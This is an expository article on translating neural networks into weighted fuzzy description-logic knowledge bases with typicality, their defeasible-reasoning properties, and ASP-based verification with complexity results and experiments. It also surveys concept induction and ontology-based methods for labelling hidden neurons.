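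φ-coherence also separates AND from OR once the knowledge base includes the biases. Add a concept X₀ for the extra input fixed at 1, with the inclusions T(AND) ⊑ X₀ of weight −15 and T(OR) ⊑ X₀ of weight −5. At (1, 0), the degree in AND must now be φ(10 − 15), about 0.007, and the degree in OR must be φ(10 − 5), about 0.993. Without the biases, both would be φ(10), which is wrong for AND.

The construction adds no strict inclusions, so it does not force X₀ to have degree 1. An individual that belonged to X₀ to degree 0.5 would get only half of each bias. Adding the strict inclusion ⊤ ⊑ X₀, required to hold to degree 1, closes this small gap.

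The stronger result depends on information from outside the knowledge base. The inclusions are the same under coherence and φ-coherence, and the activation functions appear in the definition of a model. A reader can reconstruct the network from the weighted inclusions and each neuron's activation function, but not from the inclusions alone.

### Typicality needs all the inputs

φ-coherence determines every output but not which inputs are typical, because typicality depends on which other inputs are in the domain. The condition applies to each individual separately, so any single input forms a φ-coherent model by itself, and in that model it is typical of every concept it belongs to. A typicality inclusion that holds in all φ-coherent models of a network's knowledge base must therefore hold for every input, typical or not, so the typicality operator has no effect.

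Alviano and colleagues also define entailment over canonical models only. A canonical model contains an individual for every combination of degrees that occurs in any model. For a network without cycles, it covers all possible inputs, of which there may be infinitely many. The typical N₂₂s are then the inputs with the highest N₂₂ output anywhere in the input space.

In the running network, this highest output is about 0.875, at an input of about (0.02, 1, 0), which is very close to b. That input belongs to N₁₀ to degree about 0.769, so T(N₂₂) ⊑ N₁₀ holds to at least degree 0.7 in every canonical model. It does not hold to that degree in the model that contains only a, which belongs to N₁₀ to degree 0.438. Entailment over canonical models can establish a fact about typical N₂₂s that is false of N₂₂s in general. To compute such entailments, *An ASP approach for reasoning on neural networks*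 restricts the degrees to a finite set of values.

### Which laws of defeasible reasoning hold

Sarit Kraus, Daniel Lehmann and Menachem Magidor proposed a set of laws in 1990 for reasoning with rules that have exceptions. Logicians call a consequence relation preferential if it satisfies the following six:

| Law | Content |
|---|---|
| Reflexivity | Typical As are As |
| Left Logical Equivalence | If A and B are equivalent and typical As are Cs, then typical Bs are Cs |
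| Right Weakening | If typical As are Cs and all Cs are Ds, then typical As are Ds |
| And | If typical As are Cs and typical As are Ds, then typical As are both |
| Or | If typical As are Cs and typical Bs are Cs, then typical members of A ⊔ B are Cs |
| Cautious Monotonicity | If typical As are Ds and typical As are Cs, then typical members of A ⊓ D are Cs |

*On the KLM properties of a fuzzy DL with Typicality* (2021) notes that there is more than one way to restate these laws when statements have degrees. The strictest requires every inclusion to hold to degree 1. In Gödel logic, T(A) ⊑ C holds to degree 1 if every typical A belongs to C at least as much as it belongs to A, so its degree in C can be less than 1.

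Alviano and colleagues prove that with Gödel logic and this requirement, every interpretation satisfies all six laws. Entailment therefore satisfies them under faithfulness, coherence and φ-coherence. In Łukasiewicz logic, the laws And and Or can fail. For example, suppose the only typical A belongs to A, C and D to degree 0.8 each. Then "typical As are Cs" and "typical As are Ds" both hold to degree 1. In Gödel logic, the typical A belongs to C ⊓ D to degree 0.8, so "typical As are both Cs and Ds" also holds to degree 1, as And requires. In Łukasiewicz logic, it belongs to C ⊓ D only to degree 0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. The implication from 0.8 to 0.6 has degree 0.8, so And fails.

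With a threshold below 1, Gödel logic keeps every law except Cautious Monotonicity. For example, let the threshold be 0.5 and take two individuals:

| | A | D | C | A ⊓ D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| y | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |

The typical member of A is x, which meets the threshold for both D and C. But the typical member of A ⊓ D is y, which does not belong to C at all. A threshold of 1 rules this out, because x would have to belong to D to degree 1 and would then remain the typical member of A ⊓ D.

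The proof of Reflexivity relies on graded typicality. In the logic of Giordano and Theseider Dupré, a typical member of C belongs to T(C) to degree 1, however weakly it belongs to C. If the domain contains only a and b, then b is the typical N₂₂. Under their definition, b would belong to T(N₂₂) to degree 1 but to N₂₂ only to degree 0.875, so the inclusion "typical N₂₂s are N₂₂s" would hold only to degree 0.875. With graded typicality, b belongs to both to degree 0.875, and the inclusion holds to degree 1.

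The change also makes some typicality inclusions easier to satisfy. Suppose the domain contains (0, 0) and (1, 0) but no input that activates the AND neuron. The typical instance of AND is then (1, 0), with a degree of 0.007. T(AND) ⊑ D holds to degree 1 for any concept D to which (1, 0) belongs to at least degree 0.007. With two-valued typicality, the inclusion would hold only to the degree that (1, 0) belongs to D. A user of the graded version therefore needs to check how strongly the typical members of a concept belong to it before relying on such a result.

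Rational Monotonicity, a stronger law, fails even with Gödel logic and a threshold of 1. It requires that if typical As are Cs, and it is not the case that typical As are non-Bs, then typical members of A ⊓ B are Cs. Alviano and colleagues give a counterexample with two individuals, and the inputs a and b provide another:

- The typical N₂₂ is b, which belongs to N₀₀ to degree 0. So typical N₂₂s are non-N₀₀s to degree 1.
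- b belongs to N₁₁ to degree 0.692, so it is not the case that typical N₂₂s are non-N₁₁s.
- The typical member of N₁₁ ⊓ N₂₂ is a, which belongs to N₀₀ to degree 0.9. Gödel's "not" turns any degree above 0 into 0, so "typical members of N₁₁ ⊓ N₂₂ are non-N₀₀s" has degree 0.

With the Pareto order, the law failed because Bob was not comparable with the others. Here every concept orders all the inputs, but adding the condition N₁₁ changes which of them comes first. Imposing Rational Monotonicity would therefore give a wrong answer about these two inputs.

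Giving up Rational Monotonicity removes one way to get from "typical birds fly" to "typical yellow birds fly". The weights still support some inferences of this kind. None of the inclusions for Bird mention colour, so Reddy would score 120 as a bird whether he was red or yellow, and he would be a more typical bird than Opus either way. Alviano and colleagues describe this treatment of irrelevant properties informally and do not prove a general law to replace Rational Monotonicity.

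## What can be verified with such a knowledge base, and at what cost?

A user of the running network might ask whether typical N₂₂s are N₁₁s to at least degree 0.8. Model checking takes little computation and determines whether this holds for a set of recorded inputs. Checking entailment covers every input that the chosen truth degrees can express, but it can take hours on a network with fewer than a hundred neurons.

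### Checking recorded inputs

To check the property T(C) ⊑ D ≥ α in Gödel logic, a program computes the degree to which each recorded input belongs to C and selects the inputs with the highest degree, the typical Cs. It then tests whether each belongs to D to at least degree α, or at least as much as it belongs to C. Alviano and colleagues prove that this takes polynomial time in the size of the recorded interpretation and of the property. The program needs only the activations of the neurons that the property mentions, so it can ignore the hidden layers if the property relates outputs to inputs.

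The choice of inputs matters more here than for an ordinary inclusion. An additional input can make an ordinary inclusion false but never true. With typicality it can do either, because the new input may displace the previous typical members. The inputs a = (0.9, 0.8, 0.1) and b = (0, 1, 0) give an example of each:

| Recorded inputs | Typical N₂₂ | T(N₂₂) ⊑ N₁₁ ≥ 0.8 | T(N₂₂) ⊑ N₁₀ ≥ 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
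| a | a | true (0.811) | false (0.438) |
| a and b | b | false (0.692) | true (0.774) |

A counterexample from a sample therefore refutes the claim about all inputs only if it is also typical among all inputs.

### Why the truth degrees are finite

If degrees can be any number from 0 to 1, entailment has to cover infinitely many inputs. For fuzzy description logics with general inclusion axioms, entailment can even be undecidable, so no algorithm can answer every question about what follows from a knowledge base. This does not automatically apply to the boolean fragment, but *An ASP approach for reasoning on neural networks* gives it as the reason for restricting the degrees to the finite set 0, 1/n, 2/n, …, 1. With n = 5, the degrees are 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.

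The activation function φ is replaced by φₙ, which computes φ and rounds the result to the nearest allowed degree. The weights stay the same. A φₙ-coherent model is one in which each neuron's degree equals φₙ of its score. Because every layer rounds its outputs before passing them on, errors can accumulate. For n = 5, the nearest available input to a is (0.8, 0.8, 0):

| Input | N₁₀ | N₁₁ | N₁₂ | N₂₂ |
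|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, exact | 0.438 | 0.811 | 0.504 | 0.844 |
| (0.8, 0.8, 0), n = 5 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| b, exact | 0.774 | 0.692 | 0.567 | 0.875 |
| b, n = 5 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The two inputs now both belong to N₂₂ to degree 0.8, and no other input on this scale exceeds that. Both therefore count as typical in a canonical model, which contains every possible input. In the exact network, T(N₂₂) ⊑ N₁₀ holds to at least degree 0.7 over all inputs. With n = 5 this fails, because (0.8, 0.8, 0) belongs to N₁₀ only to degree 0.4. It still fails with n = 10, where (0.5, 1, 0) has the highest N₂₂ degree, 0.9, but belongs to N₁₀ only to degree 0.6. Rounding can also make a false claim true. If b is the only recorded input, T(N₂₂) ⊑ N₁₀ ≥ 0.8 is false for the exact outputs and true for the rounded ones.

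Alviano and colleagues prove that the finite semantics approximates the fuzzy one. They round an individual's degrees in a fuzzy interpretation to multiples of 1/n. If the original degrees satisfy a neuron's equation exactly, the difference between the two sides of the rounded equation shrinks to 0 as n grows. If they do not, the difference stays above some fixed positive number for all large enough n. The proof requires φ and the operations for "and", "or" and "not" to be continuous. Gödel's "not" jumps from 1 to 0, so the finite version defines "not" of a degree a as 1 − a.

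The theorem does not establish how large n has to be. A state the network can have may violate the rounded equations at every n, although the error becomes arbitrarily small as n grows, and a state the network cannot have may satisfy them when n is small. An entailment computed with n = 5 therefore holds for the rounded network, but the theorem does not show that it holds for the original.

### Encoding the question as a search problem

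Answer set programming (ASP) is a method for solving search problems. The user writes rules that generate candidate solutions and constraints that eliminate some of them, and a solver finds the candidates that remain, called answer sets. *An ASP approach for reasoning on neural networks* encodes the question of whether T(C) ⊑ D ≥ α follows from a knowledge base like this:

1. The program introduces one individual to represent a typical C. One is enough, because φₙ-coherence constrains each individual separately.
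2. A rule assigns it one of the n + 1 degrees for each concept name, in every possible combination.
3. Further rules compute its degrees in compound concepts, using the operations of the chosen fuzzy logic.
4. A constraint eliminates every candidate in which some neuron's degree differs from φₙ of its score. Since the solver works with whole numbers, the encoding multiplies the weights by a power of ten and drops the remaining decimals.
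5. A preference keeps only the answer sets that give the individual the highest degree in C.
6. The inclusion follows if the individual satisfies it in all the answer sets that are left.

For the running network with n = 5, step 2 generates 6⁹ = 10,077,696 candidates. Step 4 leaves 216 of them, one for each combination of the three input degrees. Step 5 keeps those with an N₂₂ degree of 0.8, including the one for input (0.8, 0.8, 0), which refutes T(N₂₂) ⊑ N₁₀ ≥ 0.7. A real solver does not list every candidate, but it must still rule out the ones that fail.

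Giordano and Theseider Dupré prove that the method is sound and complete for φₙ-coherent entailment over canonical models.

### How hard the problem is

The encoding gave a first upper bound of Πᵖ₂ on the complexity of entailment. Problems in this class involve checking whether every candidate of one kind has a suitable response of another kind. Here, entailment requires that, for every answer set, either the inclusion is satisfied or another answer set gives the individual a higher degree in C. The bound applies to both the Gödel and Łukasiewicz versions of the finitely valued boolean fragment with typicality.

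Alviano, Giordano and Theseider Dupré (2023), in *Complexity and scalability of defeasible reasoning in many-valued weighted knowledge bases*, proved that the problem for the Gödel version with graded typicality is complete for P^NP[log]. This is the class of problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve with a logarithmic number of questions to an NP oracle, a hypothetical device that determines in one step whether a search problem has a solution. One could find the highest possible degree of membership in C by asking whether any individual belongs to C to at least degree 0.5, then to at least 0.75 or 0.25 depending on the answer, and so on. One more question determines whether some individual with that degree violates the inclusion. The published proof instead uses up to 2n questions in parallel, which an older theorem shows to be equally powerful.

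To prove that the problem is no easier than this, the paper translates a known hard problem into a weighted knowledge base. The hard problem is to decide, given a list of clauses such as "x or not y", whether the largest number of clauses that can be true together is even. The knowledge base has a concept for each variable, a concept for each clause, and a concept Sat whose degree is the fraction of clauses that are true. The typical members of Sat are then the assignments that make as many clauses true as possible. A chain of further concepts computes whether the number of true clauses is even, so the answer is yes exactly when the typical members of Sat belong to the last concept in the chain. The difficulty comes from the typicality operator, which turns a question about a network into an optimisation problem.

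The knowledge base in this proof contains only weighted typicality inclusions, like one translated from a network. To force each variable to be 0 or 1, the proof gives its concept an inclusion that refers back to that same concept, which in a network would be a neuron feeding into itself. Replacing this loop with a separate input neuron for each variable, connected to the variable's neuron with the same large weight, has the same effect. The hardness therefore extends to networks without cycles, at least with the activation function from the proof, which is linear between 0 and 1 and flat elsewhere.

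| Task | Logic | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Model checking on recorded inputs | Boolean fragment of fuzzy ALC with typicality | polynomial time |
| Entailment with all degrees from 0 to 1 | Fuzzy description logics with general inclusion axioms | can be undecidable |
| φₙ-coherent entailment | Finitely valued boolean fragment, Gödel or Łukasiewicz, two-valued typicality | in Πᵖ₂ |
| φₙ-coherent entailment | Finitely valued boolean fragment, Gödel, graded typicality | P^NP[log]-complete |

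### How large a network the solvers can handle

The first tests used very small networks. *From Common Sense Reasoning to Neural Network Models* (Bartoli, Botta and colleagues, 2022) describes one trained on the first of the MONK's problems, a set of classification tasks about imaginary robots. The network has 17 binary inputs, which encode six attributes such as head shape and jacket colour, three hidden neurons and one output. A robot belongs to the class if its jacket is red or its head and body have the same shape. With n = 5, the solver proved that typical members of the output concept satisfy this rule to degree 1. It also proved properties of the hidden neurons, for example that robots that activate the first one most strongly have a red jacket, or neither their head nor their body has the first of the three shapes. Such properties partly describe what a hidden neuron responds to,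 but someone had to guess them before the solver could check them. There are only 432 possible robots, so running the network on all of them would have answered the same questions.

The original encoding already performed poorly with 20 binary inputs and 150 inclusions. Before it searches, an ASP solver replaces the variables in each rule with all their possible values, which produces a huge number of combinations when the rule computes a weighted sum. Alviano and colleagues avoided this by checking only which interval the sum falls into, which is enough to determine the rounded output. They also tried an "order encoding", which represents a degree by a series of statements of the form "the degree is at least v/n".

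They tested the new encodings on fully connected networks with random weights, two hidden layers and one output. The question was always whether typical members of the output concept belong to at least one of the first two input concepts to degree 0.5 or more. There were ten networks of each size, and the solver had 30 minutes for each. These are the results for the order encoding, with average times for the solved cases only:

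| Neurons | Inputs | Inclusions | Solved, 5 degrees | Average time | Solved, 10 degrees | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 580 | 9 of 10 | 139 s | 4 of 10 | 393 s |
| 100 | 20 | 2,360 | 6 of 10 | 30 s | 5 of 10 | 24 s |
| 200 | 40 | 9,520 | 7 of 10 | 79 s | 5 of 10 | 242 s |
| 400 | 80 | 38,240 | 6 of 10 | 309 s | 5 of 10 | 412 s |

The largest networks in these entailment tests have 400 neurons and, with ten degrees, 10⁸⁰ possible inputs. With ten degrees, the solver solved fewer of the smallest networks than of the largest, so size alone does not predict whether it will finish. The results do not distinguish inclusions that the solver proved from those it refuted, although a refutation needs only one counterexample and a proof has to exclude all of them. The success rate on random weights may also be weak evidence of how the solver would perform on trained networks.

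### Recognising emotions

The most realistic tests are in the 2023 preprint in which Alviano and colleagues also prove the approximation theorem. They used photographs of faces from RAF-DB, a collection of almost 30,000 images labelled with basic emotions. The program OpenFace 2.0 measured how strongly each face showed 17 "action units", or contractions of particular facial muscles. For example, AU12 pulls up the corners of the lips in a smile and AU6 raises the cheeks. The networks received these 17 intensities, not the images. Psychologists have studied which action units go with which emotions, so the researchers had known relationships to test. They chose n = 5 because human coders rate each action unit as absent or at one of five intensities.

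For model checking, they selected 4,283 images labelled as surprise, fear, happiness or anger. The classes were very uneven, so they removed images from the larger ones and added altered copies to the smaller ones, which gave 5,975 images. The network had three hidden layers with 1,800, 1,200 and 600 neurons, or about 2.9 million connections in total. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, was 0.744. The test set contained 1,194 images. The table gives the number of typical faces that violate each property at four thresholds:

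| Emotion | Typical faces | Property | ≥ 1/5 | ≥ 2/5 | ≥ 3/5 | ≥ 4/5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise | 294 | AU1, AU2 or AU5 | 54 | 66 | 79 | 140 |
| Surprise | 294 | AU1, AU5, AU15, AU20 or AU26 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 59 |
| Fear | 45 | AU1, AU2, AU4 or AU5 | 7 | 9 | 10 | 21 |
| Fear | 45 | AU1, AU2, AU4, AU5, AU20 or AU26 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 9 |
| Happiness | 255 | AU12 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 35 |
| Happiness | 255 | AU6 or AU12 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 32 |
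| Happiness | 255 | AU6 and AU12 | 6 | 15 | 23 | 98 |
| Happiness | 255 | AU1, AU6, AU12 or AU14 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 22 |
| Anger | 212 | AU4, AU5, AU7 or AU23 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 44 |

A property holds only if nothing violates it. Typical happy faces show AU12 to at least degree 2/5, but the claim fails at 3/5 because one of these faces has an intensity of only 2/5. Without the typicality operator, "happy faces show AU12" fails even at 1/5, since it also covers faces that the network rates as only slightly happy.

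So many faces count as typical because the scale is coarse. Every output above 0.9 rounds to 1, so the 255 typical happy faces are those that the network classifies as happy with high confidence. The translation into a knowledge base does not cover this network, because its hidden neurons use ReLU activations, whose values can exceed 1, and each output depends on the weighted sums of all four output neurons. Model checking still works, because it needs only the recorded inputs and outputs.

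For entailment, the researchers used 8,835 images to train a smaller network to distinguish happiness from other emotions. The network had hidden layers of 50 and 25 neurons and used logistic activation functions throughout. It achieved an F1 score of 0.831. Its 2,125 connections and 76 biases gave 2,201 weighted inclusions. Each of the 17 inputs could take six degrees, giving 6¹⁷, or about 17 trillion, possible combinations. The test set had 2,651 images, 390 of them typical happy faces.

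| Property of typical happy faces | Threshold | Test set | All inputs on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| AU1, AU6, AU12 or AU14 | 1/5 | holds | holds (minutes) |
| AU1, AU6, AU12 or AU14 | 2/5 | holds | no result after hours |
| AU1, AU6, AU12 or AU14 | 3/5 | holds | no result after hours |
| AU1, AU6, AU12 or AU14 | 4/5 | fails | fails (seconds) |
| AU6 or AU12 | 1/5 | holds | holds |
| AU6 or AU12 | 3/5 | holds | fails |

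The most informative result is in the last row, where none of the 390 typical happy faces in the test set violates the property, but the solver found a combination of action units that does. The rounded network classifies this combination as a happy face with the highest confidence it can output, even though AU6 and AU12 are both below 3/5. Entailment covers all combinations of inputs, however unlikely, so this one may never occur in a real face.

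Users can exclude combinations they consider impossible by adding strict inclusions to the knowledge base. When the researchers assumed that AU9, AU10 and AU17 are absent from happy faces and set them to 0, the solver proved the property with four action units at 3/5 and the one with two at 2/5. Both proofs took hours and apply only to faces without those three movements.

Two variations show how much the running time depends on input scaling and network size. In one, the researchers kept the network structure but did not rescale the intensities, so the intensities were generally lower. The solver then refuted the property with four action units at 2/5 in seconds and proved it at 1/5 in minutes, which settled every threshold. In the other, they used a single hidden layer of eight neurons, with about 150 inclusions. This network was similarly accurate and had the same number of possible inputs,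 but the solver checked the properties in a few seconds. A user who wants proofs is therefore better off training the smallest network that is accurate enough.

Proving a property such as "typical happy faces show AU6 or AU12" can help determine whether the network relies on the features that experts would expect. It does not imply that a face with these action units will be classified as happy, or that the classification is correct. A sad face that the network confidently mistakes for a happy one counts as a typical happy face. The property also does not cover less confident cases, where mistakes are presumably more common.

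### Time and answer set programs

A knowledge base translated from a network describes its stable states, but not how a network with cycles reaches them. *Temporal Many-valued Conditional Logics* (Alviano, Giordano and Theseider Dupré, 2024) adds the operators "next", "until", "eventually" and "always" to a propositional version of the many-valued logic with typicality. In each world, a proposition then has a degree at each time point instead of a single degree, and the typicality order can change from one time point to the next. In Gödel logic, the degree of "eventually A" is the highest degree that A has from now on (or the limit, if there is no highest), and the degree of "always A" is the lowest. One could then ask whether a neuron that is typically active at the start eventually becomes inactive. This preliminary report develops the logic and applies it to argumentation, where arguments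 support or attack each other with different strengths.

The network experiments use answer set programming to check the knowledge base. *A framework for Conditional Reasoning in Answer Set Programming* (Alviano, Giordano and Theseider Dupré, 2025) reverses these roles and uses a weighted knowledge base to reason about an answer set program. Each answer set describes a possible situation, which gets a separate score for each aspect, as Tom and Bob got scores as employees and as students. A user can check, for example, whether typical employees have a boss in the program's answer sets, which is useful when there are too many answer sets to inspect by hand. The framework is two-valued, so the weights affect only the order of typicality.

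## How else have description logics been used to describe trained networks?

A weighted knowledge base has a concept for every neuron but does not explain what a hidden neuron such as N₁₁ responds to. Other researchers start with concepts that people already understand, such as "window" or "freight train", and look for the ones that match a network's behaviour.

### Finding a concept that fits the outputs

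In *Explaining Trained Neural Networks with Semantic Web Technologies*, Sarker, Xie, Hitzler and colleagues (2017) started with a network's outputs. They treated the inputs that the network assigns to a class as positive examples and other inputs as negative examples. A program called DL-Learner then searches for a class expression that contains all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. A class expression is a concept built from the names and roles of an ontology. DL-Learner prefers short expressions and returns approximate ones if it finds no exact solution.

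DL-Learner can solve Michalski's trains, a standard machine learning exercise in which the task is to find what distinguishes two groups of train drawings. Each train is an individual, the role hasCar links it to its cars, and each car belongs to classes such as Open, Closed or Short. DL-Learner finds ∃hasCar.(Closed ⊓ Short), which means that every train in the first group has a car that is both closed and short, and no train in the second group does. This description needs a role, and the translation of a perceptron has none.

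In their first experiment, Sarker and colleagues used six photographs from ADE20K, a collection of about 20,000 scenes, each with a list of the objects in it. Three had the label "outdoor warehouse" and served as positive examples. The other three had the label "indoor warehouse".

| Photograph | Objects |
|---|---|
| Outdoor 1 | road, window, door, wheel, sidewalk, truck, box, building |
| Outdoor 2 | tree, road, window, timber, building, lumber |
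| Outdoor 3 | hand, sidewalk, clock, steps, door, face, building, window, road |
| Indoor 1 | shelf, ceiling, floor |
| Indoor 2 | box, floor, wall, ceiling, product |
| Indoor 3 | ceiling, wall, shelf, floor, product |

The role "contains" linked each photograph to its objects, and the objects belonged to classes in SUMO, an ontology of about 25,000 general terms. Roads, windows and buildings appear in all three outdoor photographs and in none of the indoor ones, so ∃contains.Road, ∃contains.Window and ∃contains.Building are solutions. DL-Learner also returned ∃contains.Transitway. The word "transitway" is not in the annotations, but roads are a kind of transitway in SUMO. Two of the ten solutions describe what the outdoor photographs lack, for example ∀contains.¬Floor.

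That last solution assumes that the list of objects in each photograph is complete. In standard description logic, a photograph could contain a floor that nobody has listed, so ∀contains.¬Floor does not follow from a list without floors. The lists in ADE20K are incomplete. In another experiment, DL-Learner distinguished eight pictures of markets from twelve of warehouses and workrooms by ∃contains.SentientAgent, meaning that the market pictures show people. One of the warehouse pictures also shows a man, driving a forklift, but the annotations the researchers used omit him.

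The ontology also affects the result. To distinguish warehouses from workrooms, DL-Learner had to exclude industrial supplies as well as furniture, because SUMO does not class a shelf as furniture. Another solution for the outdoor warehouses was ∃contains.SelfConnectedObject, where a self-connected object is one that does not consist of disconnected parts. Shelves and boxes also seem to fit this definition, so the expression can separate the photographs only if SUMO does not class shelves and boxes as self-connected objects.

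Sarker and colleagues expected background knowledge to make descriptions shorter. Suppose two rules describe a network: an oak with property q belongs to class r, and a maple with property q belongs to class r. If the ontology classifies oaks and maples as trees, one rule about trees can replace both. But the new rule also applies to birches with property q, which neither original rule covers, so it may not describe the network correctly.

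In these experiments, the researchers used the scene labels from ADE20K and assumed that a trained network had assigned them, so none of the experiments tested a description against a network. Even with a real network, if ten expressions fit six photographs equally well, we could not tell which property, if any, the network uses.

### Labelling hidden neurons

The same search can describe a hidden neuron if the positive examples are the inputs that activate it strongly and the negative examples are those that activate it weakly. *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (2023) defines this task, called concept induction: given a knowledge base K, positive examples P and negative examples N, find a class expression E such that K entails E(p) for every p in P and does not entail E(n) for any n in N. The background knowledge was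 a hierarchy of about 2 million classes from Wikipedia. Existing programs can be very slow because they call a logical reasoner so often, so the paper used ECII, which *Efficient Concept Induction for Description Logics* (Sarker and Hitzler, 2018) introduced for such cases. ECII makes far fewer calls but considers fewer expressions.

In *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* (2024), the labels include "building" for one neuron and "footboard, chain" for another, the second meaning images that show both objects. Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2026), in *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, repeated the procedure on a network that classifies photographs into ten types of scene, such as bathrooms, streets and snowy mountains. It works like this:

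1. Run the network on 793 test images and record the activations of 64 hidden neurons.
2. For each neuron, find its highest activation. Images that reach at least 80% of it are positive examples, and images that reach at most 20% are negative examples.
3. Use ECII to find an expression with high coverage, which is the share of these images that it puts on the correct side.
4. Search Google for up to 100 images of the label and run the network on 80% of them. The label is confirmed if at least 80% of those images activate the neuron.
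5. Use the remaining images for a Mann–Whitney U test, which ranks all activations and checks whether images of the label rank higher than images of other labels.

The last two steps are necessary because high coverage can be misleading. With 5 positive and 95 negative examples, an expression that fits no image has a coverage of 0.95.

The researchers confirmed labels for 32 of the 64 neurons, and 29 of these also passed the statistical test. Six neurons share the label "snowy mountain". These are some of the confirmed labels:

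| Neuron | Label | Images of the label that activate it | Other images that activate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 | crosswalk | 81.3% | 23.4% |
| 22 | dishwasher | 96.2% | 24.6% |
| 60 | broccoli, cheese | 93.8% | 39.0% |
| 0 | snowy mountain | 95.0% | 52.6% |
| 28 | cars | 97.5% | 72.8% |
| 23 | fence | 98.8% | 77.9% |

Sen Sarma and colleagues define the figures in the last column as the share of a label's images that activate a different neuron, but their other results fit only the reading given here. In their statistical test, the median activation on other images is above 0 for exactly those neurons where the column's figure is more than half. This also suggests that any activation above 0 counts, however weak.

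For 18 of the 32 confirmed neurons, more than half of the images that don't show the labelled feature still activate the neuron, so the label is a poor guide to what an active neuron means. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 images show a fence. About 99 of them activate neuron 23, but so do about 701 of the other 900, so only 12% of the images that activate it show a fence. The same calculation gives 28% for the crosswalk neuron. Neuron 23 passed the statistical test because fence images activate it more strongly on average, which is much weaker evidence than the label "fence" suggests. Some neurons also respond to several unrelated features, which a single label cannot express.

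### Newer results on sound and images

Das and Hitzler (2026), in *Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification*, applied concept induction to two multilayer perceptrons, the type of network that Giordano and Theseider Dupré translate. One classifies music by genre with 94% accuracy, and the other recognises instruments with 81% accuracy. Both receive 57 measurements of a three-second recording, and each has 32 neurons in its last hidden layer.

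The researchers turned the measurements into tags, which serve as concepts. For example, a recording is Soft if its average energy is in the lowest quarter of the training data, Loud if it is in the highest quarter, and neither if it is in between. The ontology contains only recordings and tags, with no roles and no hierarchy, so every description is in the boolean fragment. One neuron in the genre network got the description Noisy ⊓ Soft, and another got Bright ⊓ ¬Rich, where Rich means that the sound covers a wide range of frequencies.

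A recording counts as activating a neuron if it produces at least 60% of the neuron's highest activation, and a description is confirmed if at least half of the matching recordings activate the neuron. In the genre network, 9 of the 32 neurons had confirmed descriptions, and 7 of those passed the Mann–Whitney test. In the instrument network, 10 neurons had confirmed descriptions, and 9 of those passed. The percentages for each neuron come from only ten recordings.

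In the genre network, four neurons missed the threshold by one recording and three only just reached it. If 5 of 10 recordings activate a neuron, its true activation rate could plausibly be from about 19% to 81%.

Das and Hitzler compare their results with earlier studies:

| Network's input | Neurons analysed | Neurons with a supported label | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, ADE20K | 64 | 19 | 29.7% |
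| Photographs, SUN2012 (Sen Sarma and colleagues) | 64 | 29 | 45.3% |
| Text | 64 | 23 | 35.9% |
| Music, by genre | 32 | 7 | 21.9% |
| Music, by instrument | 32 | 9 | 28.1% |

In every study, most neurons have no supported label. The shares of neurons with supported labels are not directly comparable, because the audio study required stronger activation but on fewer of the matching examples.

*Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi, 2026), the largest and newest study so far, examined four types of image network at three depths. An earlier study found that such networks can often classify photographs of plants from a small patch that shows little or nothing of the plant. The new study looked for visual properties of these patches, such as edges and textures, that are associated with the activation of hidden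 neurons.

The researchers started with 105,000 combinations of a neuron and a family of visual properties. DL-Learner found an expression for 77,027 of them, and 48,013 were suitable for a statistical test on new images. Of these, 13,164 passed, or 27.4% of those tested and 12.5% of all combinations. To pass, a combination needed a significant difference in activation of at least medium size, which means that a random patch matching the expression had to activate the neuron more strongly than a random non-matching one at least about two times out of three.

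The average pass rate fell from 40.2% in the middle layers to 12.0% in the deepest ones. Part of this drop may be due to the choice of tests, because the two most successful families, edges and Gabor filters (which measure stripes of a given direction and width), were tested only in the middle layers. But Tamura textures, which describe properties such as coarseness, were tested at all three depths, and their rate also fell, from 55.2% to 33.6%. Simple visual properties therefore seem to describe deep neurons less well. Dalal and colleagues note that these associations do not establish which properties influence the network's decisions. That would require changing a property and checking whether the output changes.

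### Reading concepts from many neurons at once

A concept can correspond to many neurons rather than one. In *Aligning Artificial Neural Networks and Ontologies towards Explainable AI* (2021), de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite trained small additional networks, called mapping networks, to recognise a concept from the activations of many neurons in the main network. They left the main network unchanged.

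They used artificial images based on Michalski's trains and trained three main networks, A, B and C, to recognise one type of train each. Each was about 99% accurate. They also wrote an ontology of trains in which, for example, a freight train has at least two freight wagons, and a long train has at least two long wagons or at least three wagons of any kind. The main networks never received this information. Each mapping network learned its concept from 800 labelled images, and another 200 were used to choose between versions of the network.

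The researchers expected that mapping networks would generally recognise a concept more accurately if it was relevant to the main network's task. A concept C₁ is relevant to C₂ if, in some consistent situation, learning that x is a C₁ lets one infer that x is a C₂. For example, being a long train is relevant to type B because a freight train that is also long is of type B. The results mostly fit the expectation. The mapping networks could not recognise whether a train had a car with an open roof, which is irrelevant to all three types, from any main network's activations. However, they could recognise long trains from network C's activations, even though being long is irrelevant to type C. This is probably because most type C trains in the data are long.

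The mapping networks first received more than 10,000 activations each. A selection procedure then went through the main network from output to input, repeatedly removing the least useful activations:

| Main network | Concept | Accuracy, all activations | Accuracy after selection | Activations left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | War train | 97.2% | 99.3% | 4 |
| A | Empty train | 99.4% | 99.4% | 2 |
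| B | Long train | 96.7% | 97.0% | 534 |
| B | Freight train | 95.2% | 94.9% | 1,247 |
| C | Mixed train | 94.8% | 97.5% | 14 |

Across all twelve concepts, accuracy after selection ranged from 92.6% to 99.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. Some concepts need only a handful of activations, while others are spread over hundreds.

The ontology can then connect these concepts to the output. For one image that network B classifies as type B, the mapping networks report a long train and a freight train. The justification consists of four statements:

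- LongTrain(i₁)
- FreightTrain(i₁)
- LongFreightTrain ≡ LongTrain ⊓ FreightTrain
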